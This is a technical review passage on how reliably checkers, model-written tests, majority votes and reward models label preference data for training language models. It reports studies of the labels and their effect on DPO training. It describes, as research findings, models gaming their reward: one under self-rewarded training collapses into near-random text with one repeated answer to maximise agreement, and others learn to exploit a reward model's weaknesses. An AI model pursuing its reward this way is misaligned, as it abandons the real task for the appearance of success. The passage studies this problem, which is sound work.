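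The formula also works in reverse. Dividing the measured 18.7 points by 0.85 recovers the true 22, but it also widens the margin of error from ±2 points to about ±2.4. This correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $a$ and $b$.

Huang and colleagues' results give a sense of the scale. The table shows what two of their checkers would report for a labeller whose true half-credit accuracy is 80%, assuming for simplicity that they never accept a wrong answer:

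| Problems | Right answers accepted, VERL checker | Measured score | Right answers accepted, Hugging Face checker | Measured score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 92% | 77.6% | 95% | 78.5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 73.4% | 88% | 76.4% |
| General science | 35% | 60.5% | 47% | 64.1% |

If two labellers are scored on the same responses with the same checker, their scores will rank them correctly, apart from sampling error. If they are scored on different datasets, the ranking can be wrong. With the VERL checker, a labeller with a true score of 76% on MATH would get a measured score of 73.9%, which is higher than the measured score of a labeller with a true score of 80% on Skywork-OR1. Rule-based checkers also fail to recognise more correct answers from stronger models, so preference data from a stronger model can look worse than it is.

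### When the checker and the labeller share a bias

The formula fails if the check treats selected and rejected responses differently. Suppose each pair has one tidy and one untidy response, 60% of each kind are right, and the labeller always selects the tidy one without looking at the answer. The labeller's true half-credit accuracy is 50%. If the check reads every answer in the tidy responses correctly but fails to parse 30% of the right answers in the untidy ones, the measured share of right answers is still 60% on the selected side but falls to 42% on the rejected side. Half-credit accuracy then comes out at 59%, so the labeller wrongly appears to have some ability to recognise right answers. If correctness is independent within each pair, decided-pair accuracy rises to 67%.

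If the check marks correct answers wrong because of a full stop or a missing box, the measured score can easily be too high, because judge models may also prefer neat layout. The score is too low if the labeller favours answers with units and a short explanation but the check accepts only bare numbers.

Using a model both to label the preferences and to check the answers makes shared errors more likely. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that together they were equivalent to about two independent judges. So a second judge may repeat the labeller's mistakes even if it comes from another developer. Majority-vote labels can also share errors with a rule-based check. If the same program counts the votes and checks the answers, a response it can't parse isn't counted in the vote and then fails the check.

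Raising the check's average accuracy doesn't necessarily remove this bias. A better test is to have people mark random samples of selected and rejected responses, without seeing the labels, and to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each group. If the estimates differ clearly between the groups, the single-factor correction is invalid.

### Code problems without tests

Many programming prompts come without tests, so developers ask a model to write them. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures the quality of such tests by the share of planted bugs they catch and the share of tests that a correct program passes. The second share has to be very high. If a suite has ten tests, each valid with probability 95%, and their faults are independent, it rejects a correct program 40% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective and rejected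 the official repair.

Wrong verdicts often come from tests written for a single implementation. Such tests can reject a different but equally good solution or fail to test the real requirement. *AuraForge* (2026) examined 179 wrong verdicts from security tests written by people and by models, and traced several of the main kinds of fault to this cause.

Model-written tests can still rank solutions well. Ficek and colleagues built a benchmark from two expanded test collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each problem they assembled five programs, ranging from fully right to mostly wrong, and ranked them by the share of the tests they passed. Models then wrote ten tests per problem without seeing the programs, while reward models scored the programs directly. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method correctly identified the best and the worst program:

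| Method | HumanEval+: best | HumanEval+: worst | MBPP+: best | MBPP+: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests by Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| Tests by GPT-4o | 76.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Reward model AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4 | 53.5 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| Reward model Nemotron4-340B | 76.2 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |

The reward models' weakness at finding the worst program matters less for reward accuracy than it seems, because only one of the five programs passes all the original tests. If a developer selects the top-ranked program and rejects the bottom-ranked one, the rejected program is wrong whenever the selected one is right. Apart from ties in the ranking, the figures for finding the best program are therefore also the strict pair accuracy. By that measure, reward models matched GPT-4o's tests on HumanEval+ and did better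 on MBPP+, though o3-mini's tests beat both. The benchmark is designed to include a right program, but real sets of responses may not contain one.

More tests helped some models. With 25 tests instead of five, DeepSeek-R1's success at finding the best program rose from 78.4% to 91.6% on HumanEval+ and from 69.1% to 80.3% on MBPP+. All the models did worse when they were shown a candidate program before writing the tests. Their tests tended to agree with the program even when the instructions warned that it might be wrong, so errors in the program can also carry over into the tests.

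Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, extended the majority vote from maths answers to code by creating pseudo test cases. They had a model write only the test inputs, then ran many model-written programs on each input and took the most common output as the expected one. When the programs came from the small model being trained, 62.7% of the expected outputs matched those of a known correct program, compared with 82.4% when the programs came from GPT-4o.

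With 62.7% of tests valid, a suite of ten would be entirely valid less than 1% of the time if the faults were independent. Jiao and colleagues therefore didn't require a perfect score. They selected a program if it passed enough of the tests and clearly more than the rejected program did, so a few bad tests needn't reverse the label. But as with maths answers, if most of the programs make the same mistake, the vote makes it the expected answer and correct programs fail the test.

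Jiao and colleagues compared real and pseudo tests by training on the pairs each produced. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the model solved 16.9% of test problems after training with real tests and 17.4% with pseudo tests. The difference is small, but surprisingly the faulty tests did no worse. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of tests, since each problem had about ten pseudo tests and only about five real ones. When they cut the pseudo tests to at most the number of real ones, the score fell to 14.8%, below the 15.4% that the model had reached before this training. Pseudo tests can therefore be useful for labelling pairs, but they are a poor way to check those labels, because a score based on the same tests would mostly measure agreement with the model's majority answer.

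### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Even a perfect comparison of final answers does not check the steps that led to them. Xinyu Zhang's study of reasoning checks gives the example of a solution that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the right answer, 45. Accepting it is a false positive if the whole solution has to be correct, but not if only the final answer does.

Zhang built a filter with four requirements for solutions to GSM8K problems:

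- The final answer matches the answer key.
- At least 80% of the arithmetic steps that the program can read are correct when algebra software recalculates them.
- No named quantity changes by more than half between distant steps without an update in adjacent ones.
- The values make sense, so that a number of people, for example, is whole and not negative.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. Of the 59,784 solutions, 46,836 had the right answer and 30,983 passed the whole filter. The filter therefore rejected about 34% of the solutions that an answer check would accept.

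This 34% is an uncertain estimate of how many right answers rest on bad reasoning. The filter can't parse arithmetic written in words, and a solution with no parsable steps passes the arithmetic check automatically, as 22% of the right-answer solutions did at first. A solution with five parsable steps can pass with one of them wrong. The consistency rule could also wrongly reject a solution in which a quantity really did change. Zhang estimates false rejections at between 1.8% and 3.5% from a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions. Neither figure can be a simple percentage of 100 solutions, so the denominator is unclear.

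If the filter were exactly right, an answer check would be a weak measure of sound reasoning. The check would accept 15,853 of the 28,801 unsound solutions, so $b$ would be 55%. A labeller with a true half-credit accuracy of 72% at picking out sound solutions would then score only about 60% on the answer check, if its choices were otherwise unrelated to the final answer.

Zhang used the filter for two kinds of training. In the first, the model learned to imitate the solutions that passed, wrote new ones and repeated the process for five rounds. In the second, Zhang added DPO on 4,426 preference pairs, each with a fully verified solution selected over one that had the right answer but failed the reasoning checks. The share of GSM8K test problems solved changed as follows:

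| Training | Before | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, no filter | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Imitation, right final answer only | 80.5% | 85.8% |
| Imitation, full filter | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| Full filter plus DPO | 80.5% | 91.2% |

Filtering on reasoning raised accuracy about 5 points more than filtering on answers. DPO added 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,319 test problems, but Zhang reports that repeated evaluations of the same model varied by 1 to 2 points. These results support filtering on reasoning but give almost no evidence that the preference pairs helped.

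An answer check can't assess those pairs, because it counts every one as a tie. Reversing all 4,426 labels would leave the score unchanged.

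## When does a high reward accuracy say little about the labeller?

Reward models agree with known answers on most grade-school maths problems, but the agreement rate depends heavily on what one counts. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models before choosing one to help build preference pairs. Several language models solved the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, and each reward model then scored each of their solutions and the dataset's reference solution.

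They sorted the results into four counts, by whether the model's solution was right or wrong and whether it scored above or below the reference. If the solution is right, neither order is a mistake. The reward model makes a clear error only when it scores a wrong solution above the reference. The table gives some of the counts, with the errors as a share of all problems (the study's own measure) and as a share of the wrong solutions:

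| Reward model | Solutions by | Right, above | Right, below | Wrong, below | Wrong, above | Errors, all problems | Errors, wrong solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-70B | Llama 3.2 3B | 647 | 398 | 233 | 41 | 3.1% | 15% |
| Nemotron-70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 697 | 406 | 173 | 43 | 3.3% | 20% |
| URM-8B | Mistral 7B | 222 | 345 | 657 | 95 | 7.2% | 13% |
| URM-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 364 | 735 | 175 | 45 | 3.4% | 20% |
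| Skywork-27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,048 | 32 | 78 | 161 | 12.2% | 67% |
| Skywork-27B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 545 | 560 | 146 | 68 | 5.2% | 32% |

The study's headline error rate is 3.11%, or 41 errors on 1,319 problems. But the language model had solved 1,045 of them, so the reward model couldn't make an error on those. It had to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one on only the other 274, and it got 41 of these (15%) wrong. Its decided-pair accuracy was therefore 85%, not the 97% that the error rate suggests.

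The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. URM-8B misjudged 13% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions, a smaller share than for any other language model Dokmeci and colleagues tried it on. They conclude that URM-8B struggled with Mistral 7B because its error rate across all of that model's solutions was 7.2%, but Mistral 7B got 752 problems wrong, which gave URM-8B far more chances to err.

They also tested Nemotron-70B on 4,919 problems from MetaMathQA, a harder collection based on GSM8K and MATH. It made 136 errors, or 2.76%, which they take as a sign that it works about as well on harder problems. But they don't give the number of wrong solutions. The reward model misjudged 27% of the language model's mistakes if there were 500 of them, and only 7% if there were 2,000.

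Comparing a solution with a reference also mixes correctness with style. When Llama 3.1 8B's solution was right, the first version of Skywork-27B scored it above the reference 97% of the time. Something about the way language models write apparently raised the score, and it would raise the scores of wrong solutions too. Such a bias matters less in most preference data, because one model writes both responses and the reward model has to separate two solutions that look alike.

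In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drew several responses to each GSM8K test problem from one model, checked the final numbers and scored the responses with a reward model. The scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily, and a noticeable share of right responses scored below wrong responses to the same problem. The second result is stronger evidence of bad labels, because scores can overlap across a dataset even when the reward model orders every pair correctly. This could happen if it scored every response to one problem low and every response to another high.

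This is compatible with 85% accuracy on single pairs, because the risk of error grows with the number of responses. Suppose a reward model scores a wrong response above a right one 15% of the time. If one right response competes with five wrong ones and the errors are independent, at least one wrong response beats it 56% of the time. Real errors tend to coincide, which lowers the figure, but a labeller that selects the top scorer from a large group can still be much less accurate than it is on single pairs.

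Dokmeci and colleagues avoided this risk in their own dataset. A judge model with access to the reference answers sorted the responses into right and wrong, and the reward model only chose the highest-scoring response in each group. The strict pair accuracy of the finished dataset would therefore measure the judge model's accuracy, not the reward model's.

### Agreement that takes no skill

On a hard problem, almost every response is wrong, so a labeller can reject responses at random and nearly always agree with the answer check. The effect is especially large with the majority-vote rewards of *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), which trains a model on test problems without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each problem, and the most common answer is presumed correct. Training uses 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for those that give the presumed answer and 0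 for the others, and makes the model more likely to write responses with above-average rewards for that problem.

The earlier figures, 37% of presumed answers correct but 92% of rewards correct, come from the start of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

If the presumed answer is right, so is every reward. If it is wrong, the responses that give it get a 1 they don't deserve, and the responses that give the true answer get a 0 they don't deserve. All the other responses are wrong and get 0, as they should. *TTRL* calls this a "lucky hit". If $m$ is the share of responses that give the wrong presumed answer and $p$ the share that are right, then

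$$
\text{reward accuracy on the problem} = 1 - m - p
$$

Suppose 10 of the 64 responses share a wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 50 give wrong answers scattered over many values. The shared wrong answer wins the vote. The 50 scattered responses correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. But all ten positive rewards go to wrong answers, and training pushes the model away from the right one. A labeller that gave every response 0 would score higher, at 94%, because 60 of the 64 responses are wrong.

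On AIME, the starting model was right in 12.9% of its attempts, so a labeller that never gave a reward would have been correct about 87% of the time. The vote's reward accuracy was 92%, only about five points higher.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends a measure that doesn't have this weakness: the share of right responses that get a reward minus the share of wrong responses that get one. This equals the factor $1-a-b$ used earlier for errors in the answer check. A labeller that rewards nothing, everything or a random selection scores 0, however rare right answers are. In the example, the vote rewards none of the 4 right responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones, so it scores −0.17. According to *Rate or Fate?*, more training can't repair a score of zero or less and may make the model worse.

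One can estimate this score for AIME from the published figures. The most common answer made up 16.6% of responses on average, and 8% of rewards were incorrect. If $x$% of all responses were wrong but got a reward, then $(16.6 - x)$% were right and got one, and $(8 - x)$% were right and got none. Right responses made up about 12.9% of the total, so the last two groups must add up to that, which makes $x$ about 5.9. Roughly 35% of the positive rewards therefore went to wrong answers. About 83% of the right responses and 7% of the wrong ones got a reward, which gives a score of 0.77.

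Over the whole set, the vote was quite informative because most of the correct responses were to problems where the vote was correct. But the training method compares only responses to the same problem. On the 63% of problems where the vote was wrong, it rewarded no correct responses.

Lucky hits raise reward accuracy more when the wrong answers are more scattered. In an example from *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong answer, as in the example with 64 responses, but only 4 of the 32 rewards (12.5%) are correct. Reward accuracy is far lower than in the earlier example, even though 31% of the responses are right instead of 6%. *TTRL* notes that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards because its wrong answers are more scattered.

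Lucky hits disappear when there are only two possible answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for pairs in which the response with the majority answer wins. With enough responses, the majority is wrong whenever fewer than half of them are right, and this reverses every label. For single responses, reward accuracy would equal the share of problems on which the vote is right. A reward accuracy of 92% on yes-or-no questions is therefore much stronger evidence about a labeller than 92% on problems with numerical answers.

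Shen and colleagues also followed the errors during a training run with a smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Reward accuracy was 94.7% at the start and 94.2% at the end. In the final part of training, 82% of the incorrect rewards were positive rewards for wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*'s experiments, these errors are more harmful than missing rewards for right answers, but reward accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

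Preference pairs can have the same problem if one checks only the rejected responses. Suppose a labeller makes pairs from the 64 responses by selecting one with the majority answer and rejecting one with any other answer. The rejected response is wrong 93% of the time (50 out of 54), but the selected one is never right. The failure shows up in both half-credit accuracy (46%) and decided-pair accuracy (0%).

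### Where TTRL's gains come from

Even with so many wrong votes, the models improved, often by a lot. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were right before and after training on each test:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
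| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

The models trained on each test's problems, without the answers, and were then tested on the same problems, so some of the gain could be specific to them. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on maths tests it hadn't trained on, and on MATH-500 it scored close to a version trained with the true answers. Results were weak on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This may be because fewer possible answers mean fewer lucky hits, but gaps in the models' scientific knowledge could also explain it.

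*TTRL* gives three main reasons for the gains: lucky hits keep most rewards correct, reinforcement learning tolerates some incorrect rewards, and the votes improve as the model does. Lucky hits can't explain much on their own. A labeller that rewarded no responses would also be correct most of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it because no response would score above the average.

The gains were also smaller on harder problems. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gains to the model's lack of prior knowledge, which would also make the majority answer wrong more often.

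Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most of the gains come from sharpening, where a model becomes more consistent at problems it could already solve. They followed individual problems through training with three models. The model was mostly right from beginning to end on 44.5% of the problems, learned to solve only 0.7%, and became substantially less accurate on 21.6%.

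Lin and colleagues also describe how the right answer to a hard problem disappears during training. Early on, the majority answer often changes from one step to the next. Each time a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes the right one rarer, until it can no longer win. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up failing or doing much worse on, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never in the last third of training.

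Vote tracking supports this mechanism, but the comparison of 21.6% with 0.7% deserves less weight. Lin and colleagues count a problem as learned only if the model's accuracy on it rises from below 15% to at least 50%, and as degraded if accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points. They class a rise from 20% to 90% as no significant change. The starting accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints, so anything the model learns very early counts as already known.

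One result is also hard to reconcile with the test scores. For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, performance degraded on 53.8% of the problems, by an average of 63 points. That alone should have cut overall accuracy by about 34 points, and the model learned to solve almost no new problems. Yet its test score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the gains to how adjustments from different problems combine. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems. In a typical batch, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote barely affects that output. Adjustments from wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while those from true answers share a direction and build up.

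Measurements on five models support this. With enough problems in the batch, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues then flipped up to 30% of the true rewards at random, which left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a fixed rule destroyed it. The rule took rewards from the longest right responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. Two labellers with the same reward accuracy can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. Such patterns are a particular risk with reward models, which may favour one kind of response on every problem. The reward model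 in their tests did do worse than the true answers.

This account and Lin and colleagues' account may both be right. Wilson and colleagues measured single updates, and training on the true answers still came out ahead over a full run. They also expect majority votes to fail when a model trains on the same problems so many times that its errors accumulate. *TTRL* went through the AIME problems 80 times, and Lin and colleagues used 60 passes.

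### Higher accuracy on fewer problems

Developers often drop pairs on which the labeller is unsure. This raises the accuracy of the labels that remain, but the dropped pairs come disproportionately from hard problems. Take a labeller that orders 1,000 pairs, each with one right response and one wrong one. Of these, 600 come from easy problems and 400 from hard ones. The developer then keeps only the 600 pairs on which the labeller is most confident:

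| | Pairs | Correctly ordered | Decided-pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All easy pairs | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| All hard pairs | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| **All pairs** | **1,000** | **790** | **79%** |
| Easy pairs kept | 540 | 525 | 97% |
| Hard pairs kept | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| **All pairs kept** | **600** | **561** | **93.5%** |

Accuracy rises from 79% to 93.5%, although the labeller hasn't changed. Most of the gain comes from the new mix of problems. If the labeller's accuracy had stayed at 95% on the easy pairs and 55% on the hard ones, accuracy on the kept pairs would still have been 91%. The number of correctly ordered hard pairs falls from 220 to 36.

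A fairer comparison counts each dropped pair as half a success, the expected score of a coin toss. The filtered set then scores 76%, slightly below the original 79%, because the labeller was right on 57% of the pairs the developer dropped. It is simpler to report coverage, the share of pairs kept, next to the accuracy. The same labeller can score 93.5% at 60% coverage and 79% at full coverage.

Pukdee and colleagues used an especially strict filter for their GSM8K test pairs. For each problem, they paired a randomly chosen right response with the wrong response that the reward model scored highest, and kept the pair only if the right response outscored the wrong one by at least 2 points. On the remaining pairs, this reward model would have a decided-pair accuracy of 100% by construction, even if it had misordered half of the original pairs. The filter suited their purpose of testing how well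 new reward models learn the preferences of an existing one. But the remaining pairs don't show how often the existing model was right, and Pukdee and colleagues don't report how many pairs they removed.

Some filters use the known answers instead of the labeller's confidence. Dokmeci and colleagues kept a problem only if two or three of the model's five responses were right. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of keeping the problem is $10p^2(1-p)^2$, which is 62.5% when $p$ is 0.5 but 8% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. They kept 30.4% of 3,610 problems with ordinary sampling, and between 17% and 23% with their other ways of generating responses. A labeller's accuracy on such a set describes its performance on problems of medium difficulty for that model, and its accuracy could be quite different on problems the model almost never solves.

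A labeller can also filter its own labels by abstaining. Shen and colleagues trained a second model on problems with known answers to check the results of the vote. This second model checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it accepts neither, no response to the problem gets a reward. On 92,160 responses from the MATH-500 run, this cut the number of incorrect rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. The method gave 97.9% as many correct positive rewards as the vote, but left only 82.3% as many problems with a mix of rewarded and unrewarded responses, which are the only problems the model being trained can learn from.

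On hard problems, though, abstaining raises reward accuracy almost automatically, because most responses are wrong and should get no reward. Shen and colleagues tried two checking models with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. The smaller checker raised reward accuracy from 61.4% to 86.8%, but the trained model's score rose only from 20.2% to 21.5%. With the larger checker, reward accuracy was 88.3% and the score was 24.8%. Qwen3-1.7B was right in about 14% of its attempts before training and about 20% to 25% afterwards. Giving no rewards would therefore have been correct roughly 75% to 86% of the time, so abstention could account for much of the 25-point jump in reward accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 3-point difference between the two final scores is about one problem.

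Filtering can still be a good way to train. If a labeller is barely better than chance on hard problems, its labels on them may not be worth keeping, and dropping the least certain ones can help even though it leaves an easier set. The resulting rise in reward accuracy is not evidence of a better labeller.

### Labels that get worse during training

A labeller's accuracy can also fall after it has been measured. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with self-rewarded training (SRT), which uses the same reward as TTRL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on large problem sets, with 32 responses to each problem, and tested it on separate competition problems.

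On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems, SRT at first raised the test score about as fast as training on the true answers did. SRT's score peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at roughly double the starting model's score. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly.

The model's reward jumped just as test accuracy fell, and its output moved sharply away from that of the starting model. When Shafayat and colleagues read the responses, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This was the easiest way for the model to make its responses agree. Agreement between responses was a reasonable sign of correctness at the start, but by the end it reflected only the model's confidence.

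High reward accuracy at the start offers little protection, as the formula for lucky hits shows. Suppose the vote is right on 37% of problems, as in the AIME example. While wrong answers are scattered, 92% of the rewards can be correct. As the model becomes more consistent, the wrong answers that win the vote take a larger share of the responses, which leaves fewer lucky hits. If all the responses to each problem agree, reward accuracy falls to 37%, even though the votes are no worse. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues describe, the votes also get worse, because a single answer can't be right for thousands of different problems.

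Whether a model collapses depends partly on the number of problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model settled on one answer to each and stopped changing, without losing accuracy. They suggest that a small set soon runs out of disagreements to learn from, while with a large set, new problems keep coming and the model is rewarded for finding a shortcut that works on all of them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent it.

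*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this pattern. In its model of training, the pull towards each problem's own majority answer weakens as the number of problems grows. A tendency common to all the problems, such as a preference for one particular answer, grows at the same speed regardless, so it dominates when there are enough problems. But when the researchers removed one such tendency from a neural network, the instability moved to another, and accuracy still suffered.

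Shafayat and colleagues made training much more stable by having the starting model vote once on every problem and using those answers as labels throughout. This worked about as well as SRT at its best, without the collapse. The fixed labels contained plenty of errors, but the model couldn't change them by becoming more consistent. A reward accuracy measured on labels like these stays valid while those labels are in use. If the labeller marks new responses in every round, as in self-consistency preference optimization (the majority-vote method of Prasad and colleagues), the score applies only to the round in which it was measured.

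Even a fixed labeller can become unreliable if it keeps scoring new responses. A reward model's parameters may stay the same while the model in training learns to write responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier work in which training against a learned proxy for quality eventually led to over-optimization. The reward model's accuracy on the original responses would not reveal this problem.

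Easier problems also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO problems on which the starting model's responses agreed most, a filter that needs no known answers. Training then remained stable for three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers to the full set. Dropping the hard problems helped here, but it would also have made the vote look more accurate than it was on the full set.

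Known answers to even a small share of the problems are enough to detect the decline. When Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, the model's accuracy on it peaked at nearly the same step as on the separate tests. Stopping training at that point preserved most of the gain. The majority-vote reward was still rising when accuracy fell, so it could not have been used to detect the decline.

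## Does training on more accurately labelled pairs give a better model?

The most direct test is to take a preference dataset, swap the selected and rejected responses in a known share of pairs, and train the same model on each version. The prompts and responses stay the same, so any difference between the trained models comes from the labels or from chance. Several groups have run this experiment, mainly on conversations and summaries, where another model has to judge the results.

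### Flipping a known share of the labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of about 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 then compared the model's responses with the selected ones in the dataset. It chose the model's responses 54.4% of the time after training on the original labels and 49.0% after training with 40% of the labels flipped.

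In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two larger models on three datasets each. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate (the share of comparisons won, with ties counting half) in all six cases, by 4 to 22 points. The largest drop, from 56.8% to 35.2%, was for Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts. Liang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels do more harm in summarising because it is a more objective task than conversation.

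Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) repeated each training run in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* with three random seeds, which shows how much the results vary by chance. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. A reward model compared the trained models' responses to 2,000 prompts with those of models trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the responses were equally good.

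They also tested two methods that try to compensate for wrong labels. Their own method gives each pair a weight and lowers it when the partly trained model strongly disagrees with the label. The other method comes from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*. It treats each label as partly right, partly reversed and partly a tie, in proportions that depend on how far the model agrees with it. The table gives average win rates in percent:

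| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, one pass through the data | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| DPO, two passes | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO, two passes | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO, two passes | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |

With two passes over the data, flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 15.5 points, far more than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.8 points). The amount of training matters too. Two passes over data with 20% of the labels flipped gave a better model than one pass over the original data (41.7% against 37.8%). But extra passes don't always help. In Liang and colleagues' summarising experiments, DPO models trained on flipped labels generally got worse after the first pass.

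The two correction methods kept their win rates at 53% to 55%, but probably not by repairing the labels. At a flip rate of 30%, Luo and colleagues' method lowered the weights of only 30% of the flipped pairs and 13% of the others. Removing all of those pairs would have cut the flip rate only to about 26%, and DPO's win rate was just 41.7% even at a flip rate of 20%. When they reconstructed PLC-DPO's corrections from the finished models, flipped pairs had received no more than their proportional share of the corrections. Both methods also beat DPO on the original labels. They may work by limiting the large adjustments that DPO makes whenever the model ranks a pair differently from its label, whether or not the label is wrong.

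Cho and colleagues' own tests suggest that PLC-DPO is better than that at spotting flips. With 20% of the labels corrupted, it gave a flipped pair a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. But their results for this kind of noise are imprecise. On a set of 80 prompts, with one training run per setting, PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 65.6% with 10% of the labels flipped to 71.3% with 20%, although the extra errors are unlikely to have improved the model.

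The original labels in these datasets also contain errors, so the difference in error rate between the original and flipped labels is smaller than the flip rate. Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong or ambiguous. If 25% of the labels are originally wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels corrects some of the wrong ones, and the error rate rises only to 35%.

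### Random errors and clustered errors

Liang and colleagues also worked out what random flips do to DPO in theory. Suppose that error-free labels would select response A over response B with probability $P$, which can be below 1 because raters differ. If chance then flips each label with probability $\eta$, the labels select A with probability

$$
P_\eta = (1-\eta)P + \eta(1-P) = P + (1-2P)\eta
$$

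Given unlimited data, DPO learns $P_\eta$ instead of $P$. For $P = 0.90$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the learned probability is 0.74. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

$$
P_\eta - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\big(P - \tfrac12\big)
$$

so flips pull every preference towards ½ by the same factor. As long as $\eta$ is below ½, the model still learns the right order, but it learns a weaker preference. In the example, the term inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss settles at about 1.05 instead of 2.20.

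The effect is even larger when one response is right and the other wrong, so that $P = 1$. DPO would keep widening the gap between the two responses indefinitely if the labels were perfect, but the gap stops growing at log 4, or about 1.39, when 20% of them are flipped.

In a dataset of limited size, flipped labels can hide weak preferences. At a flip rate of $\eta$, detecting a slight preference as reliably as with no flipped labels takes roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many when $\eta$ is 20% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

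The experiments partly fit this account. In Luo and colleagues' two-pass runs, flipping 30% of the labels only lowered the share of unflipped test pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly from 66.7% to 65.3%, although the win rate fell by 15.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on film reviews moved away from its starting point more slowly when they flipped 10% or 30% of the labels. Flipping 40% lowered their conversation model's ranking accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2%, as one would expect if there were too few pairs to overcome the noise.

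Real labelling errors on maths and code tend to cluster on hard problems. Suppose a majority vote is wrong on 20% of problems, and every pair has one right and one wrong response. The error rate $\eta$ is then 0 on 80% of the problems and 1 on the other 20%. With the average $\eta$ of 0.2, the formula would predict that the model learns the right order on every problem, but applied to each problem separately, it predicts that the model learns the wrong order on 20% of them. Training on more pairs from the same problems would reinforce the mistake.

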